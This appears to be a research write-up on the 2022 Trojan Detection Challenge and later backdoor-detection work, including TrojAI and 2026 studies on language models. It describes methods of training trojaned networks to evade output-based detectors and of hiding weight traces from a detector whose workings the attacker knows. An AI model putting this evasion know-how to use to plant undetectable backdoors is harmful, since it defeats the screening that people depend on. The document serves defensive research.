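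After allowing for the flaw, Mazeika and colleagues found that all three winning methods still beat the baseline trojans. They do not give the corrected scores or the results for each detector, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For example, an entry that had pushed the accuracy-based detector down to 30% would have a corrected score of at least 70%. It could still beat the baseline's 73.9%, but would be far from undetectable. The flaw does not affect the finding that MNTD's AUROC fell to chance level.

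### Why MNTD's failure was surprising

Mazeika and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had completely fooled MNTD in what they call a white-box manner, meaning that the organizers trained the detector on the same trojans it had to detect. "White-box" usually describes someone who can see inside a system, but MNTD uses only a network's outputs.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the attacker evaded MNTD by tailoring the trojans to a finished detector. Entrants in the competition had a harder task. The server trained a new MNTD after they submitted, so their trojans had to leave nothing that the new detector could learn to recognize.

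Xu and colleagues chose some of MNTD's weights at random so that the attacker would not have the finished detector. Its AUROC on MNIST was still 88.5% for patch trojans and 81.9% for blended ones. Across their nine tests, which also covered speech, text and electricity-meter data, AUROC ranged from 75.6% to 97.3%. Those detectors were trained on standard trojans. The competition's MNTD had the further advantage of being trained on the entrant's own trojans, yet it did no better than guessing.

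MNTD had also reliably detected trojans unlike any in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained it only on all-to-one attacks, then tested it on MNIST trojans that cause each digit to be classified as the next one, such as a 3 as a 4. It achieved an AUROC of 99.95%. In the competition, it failed on trojans from the same source as its training examples, which should have been an easier test.

MNTD may have failed partly because it had only about 320 networks to learn from each time, far fewer than Xu and colleagues normally used. But that alone would not explain a complete failure. In another of their experiments, MNTD learned from a few hundred networks that told dogs from cats, then was tested on networks with a structure it had not seen in training. Its AUROC was between 81% and 90%, depending on the structure. Those trojans were not designed to be evasive, so the result suggests that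 MNTD can learn from a small training set when trojaned and clean networks differ clearly.

### Detectors that took no part in the scoring

All three detectors in this track use a network's outputs, not its weights. Two networks can give nearly the same outputs on all the images these detectors use and still have weights that differ in a consistent way, so an entrant could get a perfect score while leaving clear traces in the weights.

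The Exness team's detector in the detection track and the later linear detector by Huster and colleagues both use weight statistics. The linear detector needs neither the trigger nor the network's outputs. Neural Cleanse and ABS, the other two baselines in the inspection tracks, did not count towards an evasive entry's score either.

The organizers' companion paper used six detectors, including a simple classifier that uses summary statistics of the weights. The notes in *论文阅读笔记——How Hard Is Trojan Detection In Dnns* describe how training trojaned networks to resemble clean ones can leave a shared pattern in their weights, which makes them easy for this classifier to detect. According to the same notes, a reviewer of the paper objected that standard trojans evaded this detector better than the evasive ones did. This is a second-hand account of a draft, but it suggests that an attacker who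 removes one sign of a trojan may create another.

The organizers left the component meant to deal with this problem out of their competition baseline. The omission probably did the baseline little harm, because no detector in this track could have detected the pattern.

Entrants had no reason to hide their trojans from detectors that did not affect the score, so the results are weak evidence of how the winning trojans would have fared against those detectors. In the Final Round, other entrants' detectors found trojans made with NJUST's method.

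## The final round: detecting the evasive trojans

In the Final Round, entrants gave suspicion scores to 1,000 new MNIST classifiers. Half of them contained trojans that the organizers had planted with the NJUST team's method from the evasive trojans track. Two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly, while two of the three published detectors did no better than guessing.

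### The design

Half of the trojans were patch attacks and half were blended attacks. In the forum post releasing the networks, mmazeika explained that the triggers and target labels came from the same distribution as in the detection track. The main change was the method of planting the trojans. A detector that did well in the detection track but badly here would probably have learned the marks of one planting method rather than signs that trojans share.

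Entrants had no labelled examples of the new trojans. On the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the organizers had asked teams to reuse their Primary Round detectors unchanged, but they had no easy way to check this. Entrants could download the networks about a day before the server began accepting submissions, so they could have spent almost four days adjusting a detector.

The task was also narrower than in the detection track, because a team needed a detector for only one kind of network. The format was otherwise the same as in that track's test phase, including the limit of five submissions, according to *The Final Round has started* (mmazeika, 2022). At least one entrant missed the deadline, which the competition's home page gave as midnight UTC on 5 November. This meant the start of that day, but the entrant seems to have thought it meant the end. The entrant asked that afternoon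 for more time, and the organizers refused.

### Why the trojans came from the second-placed team

Sources differ on whose method produced the trojans in the final round. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022) page said the networks would be made with "the winning submission" to the evasive trojans track, which would mean Di Tang's. Mazeika and colleagues state that the organizers used NJUST's method, which they call both the "winning method" and one of the top three. NJUST came second, so "winning" fits only in the sense of prize-winning, since the top three teams all won money.

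The organizers have not explained the change of plan. They mention that NJUST's trojans greatly improved on the baseline, but so did those of the other two winning entries. The order of the top three may have still been uncertain when the organizers had to choose a method and train 500 trojaned networks with it. On 27 October, mmazeika wrote that they were still checking the winners' submissions and had not finalized the rankings, and they published the new networks four days later.

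The organizers may also have used NJUST's method because Di Tang was taking part in the round and would otherwise have been detecting its own trojans. They had planned to bar the first-place evasive team from Final Round prizes for the same reason. It is not public whether they lifted the bar or how they divided the prize money.

The substitution probably didn't make the round much easier for the published detectors, because the gap between Di Tang and NJUST in the evasive trojans track was small enough to be chance. No detector in that track inspected the weights. The substitution could have mattered more for one that did, because Di Tang's method might have left a weaker or stronger trace in them than NJUST's.

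### The scores

As in the detection track, 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks form 250,000 pairs.

| Detector | Final Round AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | Detection track AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tang | 100.00% | at most 12 | not in the top three |
| IUB | 100.00% | at most 12 | not in the top three |
| Exness | 99.7% | about 750 | 99.98% |
| Neural Cleanse | 60.3% | about 99,250 | 73.7% |
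| MNTD | 49.8% | about 125,500 | 63.4% |
| ABS | 49.0% | about 127,500 | 62.9% |

The top two rankings were probably both flawless, although rounding could hide up to 12 misordered pairs in each score. The NeurIPS workshop programme lists two first-place teams for this round, even though the organizers had a second measure for breaking ties, the area under the precision-recall curve. Two flawless rankings would tie on that measure too.

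With 500 networks in each group, the standard error of a guessing detector's AUROC is √(1,001 / 3,000,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. MNTD and ABS were both within one point of 50%, so neither can be distinguished from guessing. Neural Cleanse was more than five standard errors above 50%, so it did better than guessing, but not by enough to be of much use.

All three baselines scored 13 or 14 points lower than in the detection track, but that track also included colour photographs and traffic signs, so the trojans may not account for the whole drop. Mazeika and colleagues made a better comparison and found that all three detectors did significantly worse on NJUST's trojans than on the organizers' own evasive trojans. Neural Cleanse and ABS don't learn from example networks, so a mismatch between training and test networks can't explain their results, though it may have contributed to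 MNTD's. The organizers don't specify which networks they trained MNTD on for this round, but the detection track's training set is the obvious candidate.

Exness appears to have done slightly worse in the Final Round, going from about 50 misordered pairs to 750, but the decline may not be real. If all the team's errors in the detection track had involved two MNIST networks, its AUROC on MNIST alone would have been as low as 99.6%. Its Final Round score of 99.7% is therefore consistent with no decline. The organizers have not published the separate MNIST scores needed to check.

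### IUB's classifier: the weights as a sequence

Mazeika and colleagues describe IUB's detector in one sentence, as a deep time-series classifier that works directly on a network's parameters. A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as a heartbeat recording. A time-series classifier learns to recognize patterns in these lists, for example to separate healthy heartbeats from irregular ones. IUB's classifier treated a network's parameters as the list and separated trojaned networks from clean ones.

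Such a classifier slides small filters along the list. Suppose part of the list is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and a filter has the values −1, 2, −1. At each position, the classifier multiplies three neighbouring numbers by the filter's values and adds the results, which gives −0.8, 1.6 and −0.8. The high value, 1.6, marks an isolated spike. A deep classifier has many filters and applies further filters to their outputs. Training adjusts all of them until the final score separates the two groups.

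The Final Round's networks were small by the competition's standards. The download was 851 megabytes, or about 0.85 megabytes per network, enough for roughly 200,000 weights.

A later report gives some idea of what IUB may have built. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes weight analysis by a team from Indiana University Bloomington. The team tried three classifiers, two of them from time-series research. InceptionTime is a deep network that runs filters of several lengths side by side to detect both short and long patterns. ROCKET uses many random filters and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs. Only InceptionTime fits the words "deep time series classifier", but the chapter doesn't mention the Final Round and may describe later work.

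Unlike heartbeats, neurons have no fixed order, but the Indiana team's features for TrojAI mostly avoid this problem. The team used summary statistics and histograms of each layer's weights, along with the largest singular values of convolutional layers, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify different patterns in its input.

If IUB instead used the raw weights in the Final Round, as the organizers' wording suggests, the classifier could still have found local patterns. In a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, for example, reordering the neurons moves each block of nine weights without changing the order within it.

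Di Tang's detector has no public description. The two perfect scores may not be independent. Reese and colleagues list Di Tang and Zihao Wang among the Indiana researchers in TrojAI. Wang has an Indiana University address in the competition report and was probably on the IUB team. The rules banned anyone from joining two teams, but they did not prohibit colleagues from entering separately with similar ideas.

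### What the detectors could have learned from

It is not public what IUB trained its classifier on. The rules allowed more material than the detection track's training set, because the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* let teams combine the datasets of different tracks. For MNIST, this would have given a team:

- 125 trojaned and 125 clean networks from the detection track;
- 125 trojaned networks from each of the target label and trigger synthesis tracks;
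- 200 clean networks from the evasive trojans track.

That makes 375 trojaned and 325 clean networks, none of them made with NJUST's method. These would probably have been enough to train a weight classifier, since Huster and colleagues found that their linear detector generally needed only about 50 training networks to work well on the competition's data.

Huster and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one kind of trojan can detect another, which is a harder task. They used classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They trained the detector on clean networks and networks with one trigger, then tested it on networks with a different trigger. For convolutional networks, the AUROC was 97% when they trained on a faint watermark and tested on a checkerboard pattern, and 99% in the opposite direction. When they didn't sort the weights first, the AUROC was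 below 50% in both directions.

The same approach failed in a TrojAI round on object detection, where the test networks differed from the training networks in several ways, including their triggers. Every version of the detector had an AUROC between 51% and 56%. The only method to exceed 80% used a form of trigger inversion.

Neither test matches the Final Round, which used a familiar kind of trigger but a new method of planting trojans. The results make it plausible that a classifier trained on the organizers' trojans could have recognized NJUST's trojans, but they do not show that IUB's classifier did so unaided.

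### Help from the unlabelled networks

The rule that let teams learn from unlabelled test networks could have made detection much easier. All 1,000 networks had the same structure and task, and teams knew that half were trojaned.

Pseudo-labelling would have let a team train on NJUST's trojans. If a detector from the Primary Round had an AUROC of only 80% on the new networks, and its scores for the trojaned and clean networks followed two equally wide bell curves, about 91 of the 100 most suspicious networks would be trojaned and about 91 of the 100 least suspicious would be clean. The team could label the first group trojaned and the second clean, then retrain the detector on all 200. Most of the labels would be correct, so the detector might learn the traces of NJUST's method.

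Clustering might not have required any labels. A team that found two groups of networks could submit the ranking in both directions without deciding which group was trojaned, since only the best of its five submissions counted.

There is no public evidence that any of the three teams did either of these things. But because they could have, the scores don't cleanly measure how well existing detectors work on unfamiliar trojans, which was one of the organizers' aims. To measure this, the organizers would have needed to run each team's Primary Round detector themselves, on one network at a time.

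### The same trojans against different detectors

NJUST's method evaded MNTD but did very badly against the winning detectors. MNTD stayed at chance level even after training on NJUST's own labelled networks, while IUB's classifier ranked NJUST's networks perfectly without any labelled examples of this kind. This is most likely because MNTD examines only a network's outputs, while IUB's classifier received the weights, and NJUST had no incentive to remove traces from those.

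NJUST also had to commit to a method before the Final Round, while the detecting teams could examine the finished networks. NJUST had no further round in which to study IUB's classifier and train new trojans against it. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can alter weight patterns to evade this kind of detector, so such trojans might well have lowered IUB's score.

As in the detection track, a high AUROC does not show what the classifier detected. It may have recognized a side effect of NJUST's training procedure that had little to do with the trojan. The organizers could have checked this by putting clean networks through the same procedure without planting a trigger, but they report no such test.

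This uncertainty matters to a defender because a weight classifier returns only a score, without a trigger that someone could test to confirm the verdict. The Indiana team suggests using weight analysis to screen networks quickly and trigger inversion to verify the suspicious ones. Verification would have been the weak step on NJUST's trojans, because Neural Cleanse, the best of the published detectors in this round, did only a little better than guessing.

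## What the organizers concluded and how far the results carry

Mazeika and colleagues drew two general, cautiously worded conclusions from the competition. The first is that a trojan's success against existing detectors "is not a strong assurance of evasiveness against all possible detectors". The Final Round is the clearest example, since MNTD and ABS did no better than guessing on NJUST's trojans while two new detectors ranked the same networks perfectly. The second is that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they call good news for defenders. They based this on the success of the Exness and IUB detectors, which worked directly on the weights.

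The published detectors scored low, but the best entrants came close to 100% on the same networks. The organizers did not conclude that trojan detection is unreliable in general.

The organizers wrote that experiments had not settled whether trojans are easy or hard to detect, and they presented the competition as a first step toward an answer. Most winning teams used different methods for different image datasets, and the organizers left open whether a single method could do as well on all of them.

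The organizers' conclusion about evasion favours detectors, but the results also support one that favours attackers. MNTD detected standard trojans well, yet entrants in the evasive trojans track reduced it to chance. The side that moved second won in both contests, so a detector's success against existing trojans is not strong assurance against new ones.

### A linear classifier on the weights

Few of the winning detectors have a public description, so the best evidence on whether trojans leave a detectable pattern in a network's weights comes from Huster and colleagues, who later tried a simple method on the competition's networks. They treated each network as a point in space, with one coordinate per weight, and tested whether a flat surface could separate the trojaned networks from the clean ones.

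Their detector is a logistic regression. It gives a network with weights x₁, x₂ and so on the suspicion score

1 / (1 + e^−(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + b))

Training sets the coefficients c and the constant b so that the score is close to 1 for trojaned training networks and close to 0 for clean ones.

A few hundred networks are too few to fit millions of coefficients, so Huster and colleagues discard most of the weights first. They train a separate classifier on each tensor, a block of weights such as one layer's filters, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers perform best on held-out networks. They then test each weight in those tensors as a detector on its own and keep the 1,000 whose AUROC is farthest from 50% in either direction.

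The arbitrary order of a layer's units, or neurons, is still a problem. Suppose a layer has three units with one incoming weight each: 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9. An equivalent network may have the same units in a different order, with weights 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. A classifier that uses the weight in the first position gets 0.3 from one network and 0.9 from the other.

Sorting each tensor from smallest to largest solves this. Both networks' weights are then in the order −0.2, 0.3, 0.9, and the last position always holds the largest weight. If planting a trojan tends to raise the largest weight, the classifier can learn this from that position. In a tensor with 10,000 weights, position 5,000 holds roughly the median and position 9,900 the 99th percentile. The sorted list is a much more detailed version of the summary statistics that Exness used. It keeps every value but doesn't record which units each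 weight connects.

These are the AUROCs on the competition's networks:

| Networks | Unsorted weights | Sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 44% | 90% |

The organizers released labels only for the training networks, so Huster and colleagues had 250 labelled networks per collection. They repeatedly held out a tenth of these for testing and averaged the results.

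These results support the organizers' view that trojans tend to leave detectable traces in a network's weights, even when attackers train the network to resemble a clean one. But the linear classifier on sorted weights did not match the competition's winner, Exness, which had an AUROC of at least 99.6% on every collection. Exness must therefore have used information from the MNIST and traffic-sign networks that the linear classifier misses.

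The perfect score on unsorted CIFAR-100 networks is strange. If these networks started from different random weights, the weight in a given position would not play the same role in each network. The classifier could then separate trojaned from clean networks only by a difference that did not depend on the order of the units, such as a shift in a layer's average weight. A trojan might cause such a shift, but so might a difference in how the organizers trained the two groups. Huster and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

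### Testing detectors on unfamiliar networks

The competition mostly tested detectors on networks much like those they had trained on. The TrojAI programme offers more evidence on how detectors perform when the networks differ. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the programme and published the final report by Reese and colleagues in January 2026. The programme ran 26 rounds, 24 of them on detection, starting with image classifiers and later covering object detection, text, game-playing agents, malware detection and large language models.

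TrojAI was a stricter test of a finished detector than the 2022 competition. TrojAI teams submitted their detectors as software, and the evaluators ran them on networks the teams had never seen, whereas entrants in the 2022 competition could download the test networks and learn from them.

Huster and colleagues entered their linear method in six of these rounds. In five, its AUROC was between 89% and 100%. In the sixth, the object-detection round with unfamiliar test networks, it was 52%. Sorting usually did not help, because most of the networks in these rounds had been fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model and their units were still in roughly the same order. In one image-classification round, sorting lowered the AUROC on one type of network from 100% to 80%.

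NIST, which ran the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that a score applies only to the dataset used and does not indicate a detector's general quality. TrojAI's evaluators tested this by taking detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and running them on networks from the other rounds. One team's detector, built for the December round, did well on that round's networks but poorly on those from the other two. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round, but even its December detectors did badly on the February networks.

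Reese and colleagues also found overfitting within a single round. In February 2021, a team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training networks and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next detector did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round's success threshold.

The organizers report that false positives were a persistent problem. A clean network can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that works much like a trigger. The organizers call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Some false positives were also more common in clean networks given more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network more robust. An honest developer who uses adversarial training as a precaution could therefore make a network look suspicious.

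False positives matter more in practice than they did in the competition, where half of the networks in the detection tracks contained trojans. Suppose a defender scans a model-sharing library of 100,000 networks, 100 of which contain trojans. At a threshold that catches 95% of trojaned networks, Exness's detector flagged at most two of the 500 clean networks in the test set. At the same rates, it would catch 95 of the library's trojaned networks and might also flag about 400 clean ones. In that case, only about one flagged network in five would contain a trojan. This estimate assumes that the library's networks resemble the competition's.

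### Did the detectors find trojans or traces of training?

The winning weight-based detectors may have detected the extra training that turned clean networks into trojaned ones, rather than the trojans themselves. Nobody appears to have settled this by giving clean networks the same training without a trigger, but several other experiments provide relevant evidence.

The closest work is by Huster and colleagues, who trained 400 Fashion-MNIST classifiers, both clean and trojaned, from scratch. A detector therefore could not identify the trojaned ones by signs of extra training. When the weights were sorted, 20 training networks were enough for a detector to reach an AUROC above 95%.

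This is good evidence that planting a trojan changes the weights of a small network in a detectable way. It does not show that the change is specific to trojans, because the clean classifiers were not trained on any triggered images. Training other clean classifiers on triggered images with the correct labels would have shown whether the detector was responding to the trojan or to any additional pattern in the training data. The trojans were also not designed to evade detection, unlike those in the competition.

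Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found a sign of trojans that is harder to explain as a general effect of training. In the last layer of a network, each class has its own set of weights. In trojaned networks, the weights for the attacker's target class often had a clearly different distribution from those for the other classes. There is no obvious reason why extra training on ordinary images would single out that class.

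Detectors also appear to respond to the details of training. Reese and colleagues report that many TrojAI detectors were robust to changes in network structure and source data, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, which honest developers also have to choose. The detectors were also sensitive to the type of trigger.

Even when a weight-based detector works, the reason may be unclear. In one TrojAI round, the average size of a network's weights was useless for telling trojaned networks from clean ones, but a classifier that received the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time. Huster and colleagues point out that one might expect trojaned networks to have larger weights, since they must react strongly to a small trigger, but they acknowledge that they have no strong justification for why the per-tensor features work.

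*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) argues that the usual training settings can change a model more than a backdoor requires, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. Training intensity had a large effect on how well detectors did. A benchmark that uses default settings may therefore overstate how easy it would be to detect a careful attacker's trojan.

### Evidence from language models

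Two studies from November 2026 come closer to separating a backdoor from the ordinary effects of training, though both use language models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read a trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the original model, which the defender trusts, from those of the fine-tuned one.
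2. Measure how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.
3. Compare each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models, and pick the token that stands out most.

The comparison in the last step is essential because most of the raw signal came from fine-tuning in general rather than from a backdoor. When Khilar ranked the tokens by their raw scores in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. With the comparison, the method's top choice was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two types of model.

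A version of the backdoor detection method also flagged two of six clean models trained with a different recipe from the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor. A similar adjustment might make image detectors more reliable, but it requires access to the original model, and entrants in the competition did not have the clean networks from which the organizers had made the trojaned ones.

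Khilar then restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The trace therefore revealed the trigger even though the backdoor did not depend on the weights that contained the trace. The choice between "trojan" and "trace" may be too simple, because training can leave a trojan-specific trace in parts of the network that the trojan does not need.

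Bulut (2026) used a large language model as the detector in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address, for example one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script made a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most, and the detector read it along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

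In all 40 cases, the reviewing model also correctly described the change of address, which it could not have inferred from general traces of extra training. The model flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that showed the change, but still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other lines.

Bulut also included a kind of control that the Fashion-MNIST experiment lacked. Some clean models had seen ".invalid" addresses in training as often as the backdoored models had, but only in tasks that asked for them. The reviewing model flagged 2 of 320 models in one such group and 3 of 320 in another. However, the script had listed the word "invalid" for only 2 of the 736 such models, so the control mainly tested the script rather than the reviewing model.

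These results show that a defender can learn what a backdoor does from a network's weights, at least in small language models, but they don't establish what the Exness and IUB detectors responded to in 2022. Even if every method of planting a trojan left the same trace, a defender could not safely rely on it without knowing its cause. Developers often train existing networks further for legitimate reasons, and a detector that responds to extra training would flag those networks too.

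### Larger models and weaker trojans

Weight analysis worked best on small models in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, in which detection became less accurate as the networks grew. A trojan in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes, while one in a small network needs larger changes that are easier to notice. They interpret this result cautiously because larger networks also produce more features, which require more training examples, and because different network designs are hard to compare.

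A network's spare capacity may matter as much as its size. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has little room for a hidden trojan. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make tampering easier to detect by using models no larger than their task requires. This is hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which have no single task that determines how large they need to be.

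Khilar cites a weight-based detector for language models whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion. The networks in the 2022 competition were much smaller, with about two million weights on average.

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion held up better than weight analysis as TrojAI's models grew. But they call large language models an unsolved security problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

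The programme's own results on language models were more encouraging. A Purdue University team won both detection rounds, each with a perfect AUROC, using BAIT, a method that searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model, the first token of the target text tends to make the rest highly probable, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable across many ordinary prompts. But it depends on the backdoor producing a fixed text, so it might miss a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour in a less specific way.

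Most contests have also used trojans that work nearly every time. The evasive trojans track required an average attack success rate of at least 97%, but an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may need a much lower rate. TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on weaker trojans. For question-answering models, the AUROC typically fell by less than five percentage points. For larger language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the original test set, but the worst did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker trojans. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that a perfect score can depend on how strong the trojans are.

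Detection also depends on how the attacker alters the model. Bulut repeated the experiment with adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model without retraining all of it. The reviewing model found none of the 48 backdoored adapters from their weights. It found 41 when it was instead given the differences between the altered and original models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, which did not need to contain the trigger. In the Final Round, by contrast, analyzing the weights revealed trojans that MNTD could not find from outputs.

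### Attackers who know the detector

The competition did not test what happens when an attacker knows how a weight-based detector works. Khilar tested this on language models by training backdoored models to keep the detector's measure low. The detector then failed to recover the trigger from any of the eight models. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change.

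This weakens the organizers' suggestion that the mark on the weights favours defenders. The mark may be hard to avoid when an attacker ignores the weights, as entrants in the evasive trojans track had every reason to do, but it may still be easy to hide from a particular detector. In all eight of Khilar's models, however, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. The attack worked only because other tokens got higher scores elsewhere, so a detector that combined the same measurements differently might have found the trigger.
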